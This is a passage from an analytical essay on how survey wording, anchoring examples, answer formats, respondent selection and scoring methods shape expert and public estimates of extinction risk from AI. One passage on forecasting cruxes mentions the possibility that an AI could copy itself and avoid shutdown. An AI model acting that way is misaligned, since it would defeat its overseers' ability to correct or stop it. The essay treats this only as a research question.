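titotal blames the percentage scale. Most percentages that people meet lie between 1 and 99, while odds usually come up in connection with things like lotteries. To titotal, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds high, though they are the same. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but not impossible would then pick whatever number sounds like that on the scale in front of her.

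Another commenter in the same discussion suspected instead that the examples had influenced the estimates. Both medians are slightly below the probability that a newborn becomes president, the rarest example quoted above, as we'd expect if people read down the list and rated extinction a little less likely than the last item.

FRI changed the scale and the examples together, so its results can't tell us which explanation is right. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning people to four versions of the question. One would give rare examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning), and another would ask for 1 in X after everyday examples, such as rolling a five with a die (1 in 6). If everyday examples have no effect of their own, the medians for extinction from any cause should look like this:

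| Version | If only the scale matters | If only the examples matter |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, everyday examples | 5% | 5% |
| Percentages, rare examples | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| 1 in X, everyday examples | 1 in 15 million | 5% |
| 1 in X, rare examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 15 million |

The scale and the examples may well have both lowered people's answers. If the scale divided them by 1,000 and the examples by another 750, the combined effect would be the observed factor of 750,000. The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If answers to each version have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, 300 people per version would be enough to measure the ratio between two versions to within about a factor of two. AI Impacts' latest sample of researchers would provide nearly 400 per version.

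### Whether specialists are affected

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the institute had thought a lot about framing effects when designing the tournament but had spent little time on this one. The size of the effect surprised the team. The employee expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than educated members of the public.

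titotal agreed that the effect would probably be smaller but pointed out how much room that leaves. Suppose that switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' answers by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Their medians for extinction by AI would then be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The disagreement between the groups would almost vanish, and the experts would be slightly the less worried of the two.

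Some evidence supports the employee's view. Participants in the XPT did use very small percentages. For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001% and the AI experts' was 0.02%, so neither group was confined to the range from 1% to 99%. A later survey asked about the same risk by 2100, and the superforecasters' median was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% in the tournament. The two medians differ by a factor of 1.7, which is small for this subject. But both figures were given as percentages, so they don't show what participants would have answered in odds.

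The point about existing views is less reassuring, because an answer scale may have shaped those views. An expert who has said 5% for years will convert it to "1 in 20" when asked for odds. But if she first chose 5% because it sounded suitably low as a percentage, the scale affected her estimate years ago, and asking for odds now won't correct it. titotal expects people who have given out such numbers to find it hard to change them later. Karger and colleagues reported that discussion in the XPT moved neither side, which fits the idea that participants had settled views but doesn't show that those views were well founded.

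We also can't identify the well-founded estimates by asking people how sure they are. In 2018 an intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 395 people in the United States to estimate the chance of human extinction and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The most common confidence rating was 100, yet 49 people volunteered afterwards that they rarely or never think about extinction.

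The best people to test would be specialists who have never published or discussed their own estimate. FRI does not appear to have published a version of its odds experiment with experts or superforecasters. In 2023, it said in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that it was testing new ways of asking about tiny probabilities, but the experiment Karger described a year later had only preliminary results. The effect on specialists could be anywhere from negligible to several orders of magnitude.

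Research on weather forecasts gives little help in choosing a format. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments by Joslyn and colleagues in which it made little difference whether people read a forecast as a probability or as a frequency. It mattered much more how well the forecast fitted the decision they had to make. Joslyn and Nichols later found that people understood probabilities better than frequencies, but earlier research had found the opposite. The participants in all these studies were reading someone else's forecast about a familiar subject, which is much easier than estimating the probability of extinction.

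### Earlier estimates in the background material

FRI gave XPT participants background documents on each risk. One reader of the results found seven earlier forecasts and survey results in the documents on AI: 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, 0 to 10%, 0.05% and 5%. The reader suspected that the experts had been reluctant to move far from 5%, the figure that appeared four times, and that the superforecasters were better at resisting its influence.

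A participant who put the risk of extinction by AI at 22% thought the list had also held some estimates down. He suspected that many people took Ord's 10%, and a similar estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, as the most pessimistic position available and didn't want to look crazier than that. The list could therefore have raised sceptics' estimates while lowering those of worried experts.

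It is plausible that the list of earlier forecasts influenced the estimates, but there is little evidence that it did. Both groups saw the list and still finished far apart, so it can't explain the gap unless experts are much more suggestible than superforecasters, which nobody has shown. The earlier forecasts were also relevant information. A pandemic specialist who knew little about AI had good reason to give them some weight, though less than if the seven had been independent. Ord's figure also covers more than extinction, so someone who adopted it as an estimate of extinction would have overestimated the risk even if Ord was right. The payment scheme may have strengthened the list's influence, because a published figure is a good guide to what other people will say.

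Participants could copy a method as well as a number. One participant recalled that about an eighth of his group had used Carlsmith's model, which multiplies the probabilities of a series of steps, with their own figures. He suspected that models of this kind tend to give about 5% whatever the truth is, because people who can't picture a step clearly tend to put its probability near 50%. Four steps at 50% give about 6%, and five give about 3%. If he is right, people who each built such a model and got about 5% have not confirmed one another's results.

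Organisers could measure how much such a list influences forecasts by collecting a first forecast before anyone sees it, or by showing it to a random half of the participants. The second method is more reliable, because people may not want to change a number they have already written down, but it withholds useful information from half the forecasters, at least for a while.

### Typed answers, menus and verbal labels

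In the 2018 survey, people typed a percentage into a box. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% for the next 50 years, 5% for 100 years and 20% for 500 years. The 100-year figure matches the 5% that FRI later got from college graduates. For the 50-year question, 34% of people typed zero, 19% typed 1%, and only 5% typed anything in between. Most of them evidently treated the box as a scale of whole numbers. On that scale, someone who believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 has to choose between 0%, which means extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. This supports titotal's account of percentages, at least for the general public.

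A year earlier, Spencer Greenberg had run several similar surveys in which people chose from 18 options, six of them below 1%. The median estimates for the next 50 years ranged from 0.00001% to 1%, a 100,000-fold difference, even though the lowest and highest both came from samples of more than 200 people who answered an identically worded question. The means across his surveys ranged only from 11% to 18%.

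A median can jump like this when nearly half of a sample answers close to zero and nearly half answers 1% or more, because a few extra people on either side then decide where the middle falls. Something similar may have happened in FRI's survey. If many respondents were already close to zero when they answered in percentages, moving the median from 5% to 1 in 15 million would have taken a much smaller change of mind than the 750,000-fold drop suggests. Comparing each respondent's two answers would show whether this happened.

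Answer menus can also exclude very low probabilities. Randle and Eckersley (2015) surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The lowest available answer was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance", and 2 in 10 was labelled "Slight possibility". Of the respondents, 24% gave extinction within a century at least an even chance, compared with 13% of those who typed their own figure in 2018. The samples also differ, so the menu may not explain the whole gap, but anyone who chose by label and thought extinction slightly possible would have reported a 20% chance.

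Offering many small probabilities as answer options can lower estimates. One survey about existential catastrophe from AI offered 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. A critic, whose own survey had simply asked for a probability, objected that having so many low options makes low answers look normal. The critic also thought that listing the smallest numbers first might anchor people, though probably not by much. However, the middle option is 20%, so a respondent with no opinion who picked it would give a higher figure than the median in any of the AI Impacts surveys. It is unclear what a neutral menu would look like, because spacing the options evenly requires first choosing between percentage points and powers of ten.

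Asking people to answer in words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the difficulty. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 34% of respondents said that human extinction within a hundred years was "somewhat" or "very" likely. If "somewhat likely" means more likely than not, they were far more worried than the people who gave percentages in 2018. More probably, many of them meant only that extinction was possible.

### Changes to the outcome and the date

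The 2018 survey asked half its respondents about humans "going extinct" and half about humans "being wiped out", and found no significant difference between the two groups' answers.

In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. When it asked for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome, the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

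This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story with a cause attached can seem more likely than the general event that includes it. But different researchers answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggests that this alone may explain the result, because the median was so close to the jump from 5% to 10% that a small difference between the groups could move it. Comparing the full distributions of answers would show whether mentioning control had a real effect.

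The survey also included an older question about an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example, and the median answer was again 5%. Respondents could have read "extremely bad" as including lesser disasters. But the explicit questions about extinction produced figures at least as high, so this ambiguity probably didn't inflate the earlier results much.

The form of a question about dates also affects the estimates. In 2016, AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which an AI milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and others for the chance of reaching it within 10, 25 or 50 years. Someone with consistent beliefs would give the same probabilities over time either way. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents didn't treat the two forms as equivalent on any forecasting question or in pilot studies, so the analysis averaged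 the two. Averaging is reasonable when there is no way to tell which form is better, but it can produce a figure that neither group gave, such as 40% when one form implies a 30% chance by some year and the other implies 50%.

Forecasters in the XPT estimated the risk of extinction by fixed dates. The organizers could also have asked them for the year by which the total risk reaches 1%. A superforecaster who gives a 1% risk by 2100 should answer 2100. If most superforecasters who gave that estimate named a much later year, we would have less reason to rely on the 1%.

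FRI defined its questions more carefully than most. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team spent about six months on definitions and wrote roughly three pages on what counts as an existential catastrophe caused by AI. Earlier writers had used "risks from AI" for anything from annoyance to extinction. Forecasters may still picture something different from what a precise definition describes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the XPT counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left, which means a loss of 99.99994% of a population of 8 billion.

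Vasco Grilo, commenting on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, guessed that many forecasters were thinking of losses between 99% and 99.99% of the population. Even a 99.99% loss would leave 800,000 people, 160 times the extinction threshold. He suggested asking about several sizes of loss between a global catastrophe and extinction. He also suggested breaking the extinction question into parts, which he expected to lower the estimates a great deal.

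The experts' medians show why splitting a question into steps might change the estimate. They gave 20% for a global catastrophe and 6% for extinction, which implies about a 30% chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone. If we split that outcome into three steps, an expert would have to give each step about 67% to get the same result. If she gave each step 40%, her estimate of extinction would fall from 6% to 1.3%. The lower figure might be better, because she has thought about the people who would survive in remote places. It might also be too low if the steps depend on one another, as they did in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump.

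Broadening a question can make two groups seem to agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% or more, and sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The institute also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, major declines in population and very low self-reported well-being. The worried group's median for that question was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%.

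Karger may be right that the two groups disagree mainly about when AI becomes dangerous, but the second question changed both the period and the outcome. At a constant rate, a 0.1% risk over the rest of this century becomes about 1.3% over a thousand years, still far below the sceptics' 30%. The sceptics must therefore think either that the danger rises steeply after 2100 or that the lesser harms are much more likely than existential catastrophe. To tell which, FRI would have to compare answers about the same outcome over both periods.

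### Ways of asking that might help

The simplest remedy is to ask for the same probability in more than one format and show people the conversion. Someone who types 5% would see "1 in 20" beside it, along with the odds of a few familiar events, and could then change the answer. This should help people who didn't realise what their number meant. If the answers still conflict, averaging across formats, as AI Impacts did with its questions about dates, would make the result depend on which average is used. For FRI's public survey, the ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 2.5%, while the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to ratios, is about 1 in 17,000, more than 400 times lower.

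FRI's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* proposes asking forecasters for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the chance of being struck by lightning. Further comparisons could narrow the range. People may well find this easier than coming up with a number unaided, but a list of comparisons that included lightning may have been what lowered the public's estimates so drastically. Organisers could check for this effect by starting some people at 1 in 100 and others at 1 in 10 million. If the two groups reach about the same estimate, the method works. Otherwise, the gap between their estimates measures the anchoring.

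Stan Pinsent suggested in the comments that respondents should first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. This method wouldn't depend on their knowledge of lightning, though he admitted it is more abstract. He also proposed checking answers against one another. Someone who gives 1% for extinction from all biological causes and 0.8% for natural pandemics would see that she had attributed 80% of the biological risk to nature, which most people would probably want to revise. These checks would also catch cruder mistakes. One XPT participant remembered teammates who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. But dividing all of a respondent's answers by a thousand would leave their proportions unchanged, so these checks can't detect an error in the overall level, which is what the change to odds affected.

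Organisers could ask people to rank the risks before giving any numbers. Rankings may be more dependable than probabilities, because the public's view of AI's share of the total risk stayed similar when the answer format changed. A ranking helps someone divide a fixed budget among several risks, but a government can't use it to decide how large the budget should be. To estimate probabilities from a ranking, organisers would have to include events of known frequency in the list, and their choice of events could anchor people again.

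Of these remedies, only practice on rare events with known frequencies, like the bee stings Karger asks about, can show which format gives more accurate answers. FRI suspects that people err in both directions. They usually ignore very unlikely events, but give them too much weight when asked about them. Pinsent expects the second error to be more common, with far more people saying 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse. If so, the published medians are too high. But Rodriguez's guess about bee stings was much too low, so the direction may depend on the subject. An experimenter could ask one group about a hundred causes of death in percentages and another group in odds, and see which comes closer to the official statistics. If the odds group were clearly more accurate, that would be a good reason to use odds for extinction too, provided the same people's answers about extinction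 stopped shifting when the examples changed.

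## Who is asked, and why discussion did not bring agreement

A median describes only the people who answered, even if the answer format is perfect. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that selection probably inflates estimates of AI risk in three groups. Many AI researchers entered the field because they believed AI could change the world, and people who think a technology is that powerful may reasonably fear it. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. People who already worry about extinction may also be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose forecasters who always favoured the incumbent, but Narayanan and Kapoor think there is too little evidence about extinction by AI to correct anyone in the same way, so people mostly keep the beliefs they arrived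 with.

Selection could also work in the other direction for AI researchers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who have built a career on AI may also prefer to think that its dangers are manageable. Believing that AI will be powerful should make researchers expect it sooner, but it's hard to say whether that belief makes them more or less worried.

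The clearest case of self-selection is the audience at a Harvard lecture in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and his host Greg Kestin, reports the audience's answers to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer was 50% beforehand and 70% afterwards (the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% brackets).

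Before Soares spoke, the median was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. People who had heard little about the subject started with much the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal, so knowledge of it doesn't explain the difference. Who attended can't explain all of it either, because the question told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and more than two years had passed since the researchers answered. But 93% of the 89 agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

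Even the 70% figure may not represent the audience. After the talk, 65% of the 89, or 58 people, put the risk at 40% or more. If everyone else in the room put it lower, those 58 were less than a third of the audience.

### What a low response rate can hide

AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of selection by keeping its invitation vague and paying respondents. In 2023 it first offered $50 to 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts then offered payment to everyone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* defends the overall response rate of 15% as normal, citing an analysis of 199 surveys. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%, but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could be expected to get about 10%. For comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* got answers from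 20% of the 826 experts whose invitations it could track.

A normal response rate can still produce a misleading median. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 would say 1%, 200 would say 5% and 400 would say 10%. Here is what happens if one group replies at a rate of 20% and everyone else at 10%, compared with an even 14%:

| Who replies more | Answers of 1% | Answers of 5% | Answers of 10% | Median | Mean |
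|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 | 28 | 56 | 5% | 5.4% |
| Those who say 10% | 40 | 20 | 80 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Those who say 1% | 80 | 20 | 40 | 1% | 4.1% |

The survey gets 140 replies every time, so a problem would not show up in the response rate. The mean varies much less than the median.

In AI Impacts' latest survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. If they were only 5% more likely to reply than everyone else (10.2% of them replying, say, against 9.7%), the median for all the invited researchers would be below 10%. About a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, so for the median to fall to 1%, the others would have to be three times as likely to reply. A difference that large is hard to believe, since the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress.

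Grace and her co-authors looked for response bias in 2023, in who took the survey and who answered particular questions, and found none that would change the results much. Other answers also suggest that their respondents were not mainly alarmists. Fifty-five percent said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. When asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower.

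On the other hand, respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher figures, so a survey that attracted such people would overstate how worried the field is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that people find the arguments for AI risk persuasive once they study them, or that people study them because they are already worried. Giving extra weight to the minority who have studied the arguments might make sense in the first case, but in the second it would count the same worry twice.

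The most direct way to check for non-response bias is to contact the people who didn't reply. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports doing this for a survey on when AI would match people. One conference speaker had refused with the words "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", which suggests that sceptics of AI progress might be missing. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed each by personal email. Three answered, and all three expected human-level AI earlier than the mean of their group, the opposite of what Müller and Bostrom had feared. But the other 25 still didn't reply, and someone who finds a questionnaire absurd is unlikely to answer it after a second email. Müller and Bostrom also compared the late answers with the earlier ones only on timing, not on how dangerous AI might be. To check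 for bias about extinction, AI Impacts could offer a random sample of its non-respondents much more than $50 to answer a single question.

### Who took part in the tournament

FRI could not hide the XPT's subject from the people it recruited. It advertised for people with relevant experience through university departments, laboratories, existential risk organisations, blogs and Twitter, and hundreds applied. About 42% of the experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement treat extinction as one of the most important problems. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had worked for more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

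This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since selection may well have raised the experts' figures. But the two also claim that forecasters overlap strongly with effective altruism, and that doesn't fit the XPT's superforecasters, who were also less worried than the experts. The claim may fit open forecasting websites better. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe by 2100 at about 30%, while the superforecasters put it at 9%.

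Experts were also much more likely to drop out than superforecasters (51% compared with 19%). One reader of the results suggested that joining a months-long forecasting contest is a strange thing for a specialist to do, and that those who stayed may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. Nobody seems to have tested this. Only 32 of the remaining experts were AI specialists, so a few people could have changed the median. If five of the most worried had dropped out and five very sceptical colleagues had stayed instead, the median would have fallen from 3% to about the eleventh-lowest of the original answers, which lies between 0.25% (the lower quartile) and 3%.

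*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He saw only part of the tournament, and FRI says that its sample included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two evaluations of FRI's report in July and August 2024, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. They considered whether FRI's choice of experts was reasonable, according to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified machine-written summary.

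How a survey defines "expert" can decide its result. AI Impacts counts anyone who has published at a leading AI venue, which includes many people who have never studied the dangers of AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined experts by their knowledge of harms from AI, and few people acquire that knowledge without first thinking the harms are serious. No profession is devoted to extinction by AI in the way that seismology is devoted to earthquakes. A machine learning researcher knows how the systems work, but she may know no more than a historian about how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

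People who find the experts' estimates more credible worry instead that generalists dismissed technical arguments they hadn't had time to understand. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the case for extinction by AI beforehand, and that a couple of months was too little time to discuss it alongside a dozen other questions. McCluskey found that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was the latest round of hype. One person thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, and McCluskey made headway by pointing him to existing work on the subject.

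But doubts about AI progress explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked superforecasters to assume that AI with general human abilities would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%, even though the experts' figure did not depend on that assumption.

### Why four months of argument changed so little

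FRI paid participants to persuade one another, but almost nobody was persuaded. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesian agents, who start with a probability and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. It is less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely when no outcome could embarrass them. Unlike a bad forecast for 2024, a bad forecast for 2100 almost certainly can't embarrass the forecaster.

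They report two supporting findings. People who strongly believed in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These people also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

But perfectly rational people can also fail to converge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that rational Bayesians can't disagree if they started from identical beliefs and if each one's current probability and rationality are common knowledge among them. It adds that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. When starting beliefs differ, discussion can even widen a gap. Suppose an expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% learn something that is twice as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Bayes' rule doubles each person's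 odds, so the expert moves to 5.8% and the superforecaster to 0.76%. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 2.6 percentage points to 5.1, while the ratio has hardly changed.

The finding about extreme long-range forecasts fits this rival explanation just as well. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people has no reason to forecast anything extreme for 2024. The misjudgement of other people's forecasts is harder to explain this way. Participants had months to learn what the others thought, and an unusual starting belief about AI doesn't explain why someone would misjudge their teammates' views. Perhaps the strong believers mostly talk to people who agree with them. That is a real bias, but someone with it can still reason soundly about AI. Confirmation-seeking would be more convincing as a general explanation if the sceptics had also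 underestimated everyone else's forecasts.

Participants gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled that by the time the experts and superforecasters met, they had been working on the tournament for months and no longer had to post in the forum. The same participant thought that other causes mattered more, such as biases on both sides, and wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. Another engaged less than he wanted because the work wore down his motivation. Damien Laird, whom Rosenberg and colleagues quote, saw comments and messages decline as the tournament went on. One participant complained that comment threads didn't suit such complicated subjects and would have liked to set up calls. McCluskey thought FRI had spread the persuasion over too many questions (59), and would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human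 to superhuman abilities.

### A second attempt with 22 participants

FRI's follow-up in April and May 2023 dealt with most of these complaints. Open Philanthropy supported it with a $150,000 grant. The study covered only AI risk and brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the XPT and had written good rationales. FRI found the concerned participants through recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff and a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement and their ability to argue, the concerned group's figures don't measure what AI experts in general believe.

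The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. Every two weeks each participant had a one-on-one call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, which here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

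| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the modest drop in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the 11 members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

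Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with or understood each other. In a final survey, each side could list the other's best arguments roughly as the other side did. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and listing an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding. But if too little time and poor communication had been the main problems in the XPT, 80 hours and regular calls should have made more difference than they did.

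Participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. From about 250 ideas, FRI selected 33 for quick forecasts. For each one, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and the existential risk if it did. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI calculated that learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

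That sounds like very little, but there are mathematical limits on how large it could be. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, so she can't expect her estimate to rise or fall on average. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above. Resolving a crux can be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant only if they disagree about how likely the crux is.

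In an invented example, a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and sees a 60% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous ability. She would move to 35% if they do and 10% if they don't. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% sees a 10% chance of that finding and would barely move either way. If we use the midpoint of their two forecasts, 35%, the expected gap between their risk estimates is about 0.35 × 35 + 0.65 × 10, or 19 points, down from 25. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the possibility that the concerned participant is wrong about the next few years. The two groups in FRI's study disagreed mostly about the more distant future, so near-term questions couldn't narrow the gap much.

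Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (a median chance of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned). But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about disasters short of extinction. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%, so the dispute isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive a catastrophe.

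The groups' forecasts came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants began from the extinctions that followed when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. This is better evidence that the groups reasoned from different starting beliefs than that they were only looking for confirmation. It doesn't show that either starting belief was reasonable, and the participants' short-range accuracy in the XPT doesn't help us choose between them.

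Such arguments seldom end in agreement in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could collect new data together, while FRI's participants had to rely mostly on arguments that many of them already knew.

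One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers they trust to change their minds only for good reasons, though it may also be conformity. Either way, the choice of participants becomes more important. If people wait for their own circle to change its mind, 40 participants from one circle provide much less than 40 independent opinions, and a panel's median depends partly on how many members the organisers chose from each circle.

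## Scoring forecasts whose outcome cannot be known in time

After months of debate, the XPT's experts and superforecasters held about the same views as when they started, and they can't wait until 2100 to find out who was right. A forecaster who spends a week on the question instead of a minute will probably never be rewarded for the extra work. Because she has no score to work for, her estimate of the probability of extinction is closer to an answer in an ordinary survey.

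### Why a market price would not reveal the risk

Prediction markets turn beliefs into prices. If a contract pays $1 when a candidate wins an election, and traders think she has a 30% chance, it should sell for about 30 cents, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher will buy and anyone who thinks it is lower will sell.

Someone who puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 3% shouldn't pay 3 cents, or even one cent, for a contract that pays $1 if it happens, because she could never collect. The seller would never have to pay. The price should therefore be about zero whether the true risk is 0.01% or 50%.

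The opposite contract pays $1 in 2100 if humanity survives. Its buyer (or her heirs) can collect, but an ordinary bond would also pay out only if humanity survives, so the contract is worth about as much as a bond. At 3% interest, $1 paid in 74 years costs about 11.2 cents today. If traders did lower the price in proportion to the risk of extinction, a 3% risk would bring it down to 10.9 cents, and a 0.38% risk would barely change it. But a rise in the interest rate from 3% to 3.04% would also lower it to 10.9 cents, so we couldn't tell from the price whether traders feared extinction or expected slightly higher interest.

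Someone worried about extinction could instead take money now and promise to repay it with interest if humanity still exists in 2100. She benefits from this bet if she is right. But if she puts the risk at 3%, she should agree to repay only about 3% more in total than an ordinary borrower would, and over 74 years the lender has much more reason to worry about ordinary default.

### Predicting other forecasters

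In the 2022 paper where they called ordinary tournaments misaligned with this task, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also proposed scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. Organisers can measure this within days, even when the question is about 2100. The researchers call accuracy about real events the gold standard and accuracy about other people's judgements a silver standard, which they would trust only where it reduces noise or bias in the estimates or helps to predict real outcomes.

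Their main tool is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had set out the year before. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
2. Each forecaster researches the question, discusses it with her own team and predicts the median forecast of the other team.
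3. The organisers pay her a prize that shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hoped-for result as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expects everyone else to try to be accurate, the most accurate answer is the obvious choice.

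Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also agree on a lazy answer. In an example from Karger and Monrad's paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick web search and 500 million after serious modelling. If all three give any one of these numbers, none of them can gain by switching. To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know that someone does, and that everyone believes hard work leads to the same answer, so Bob can match Anna only by doing the work himself.

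The assumption that hard work leads forecasters to the same answer looks false for extinction by AI, because experts and superforecasters worked on that question for months and their estimates still differed by a factor of eight. The assumption is often reasonable for forecasts of oil prices.

The paper also has a more general model, in which a forecaster cares about the truth as well as the prize. If α is the weight she gives to the truth and π the weight she gives to the prize, her best report is

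(α × her best estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π).

In the model, each forecaster relies only on her own research, and the errors in everyone's research average out to zero. Her own result is then her best guess both of the truth and of what the others will say, so she reports it. A bigger prize gives her a reason to do more research. This conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions that forecasters share no biases and have not seen a published estimate.

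Some of the practical problems can be solved. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep team members anonymous or use more than two teams. A forecaster might also ignore something she knows because she doubts that the other team knows it. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. In a large tournament, she should therefore usually use it in her forecast.

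### Experiments with reciprocal scoring

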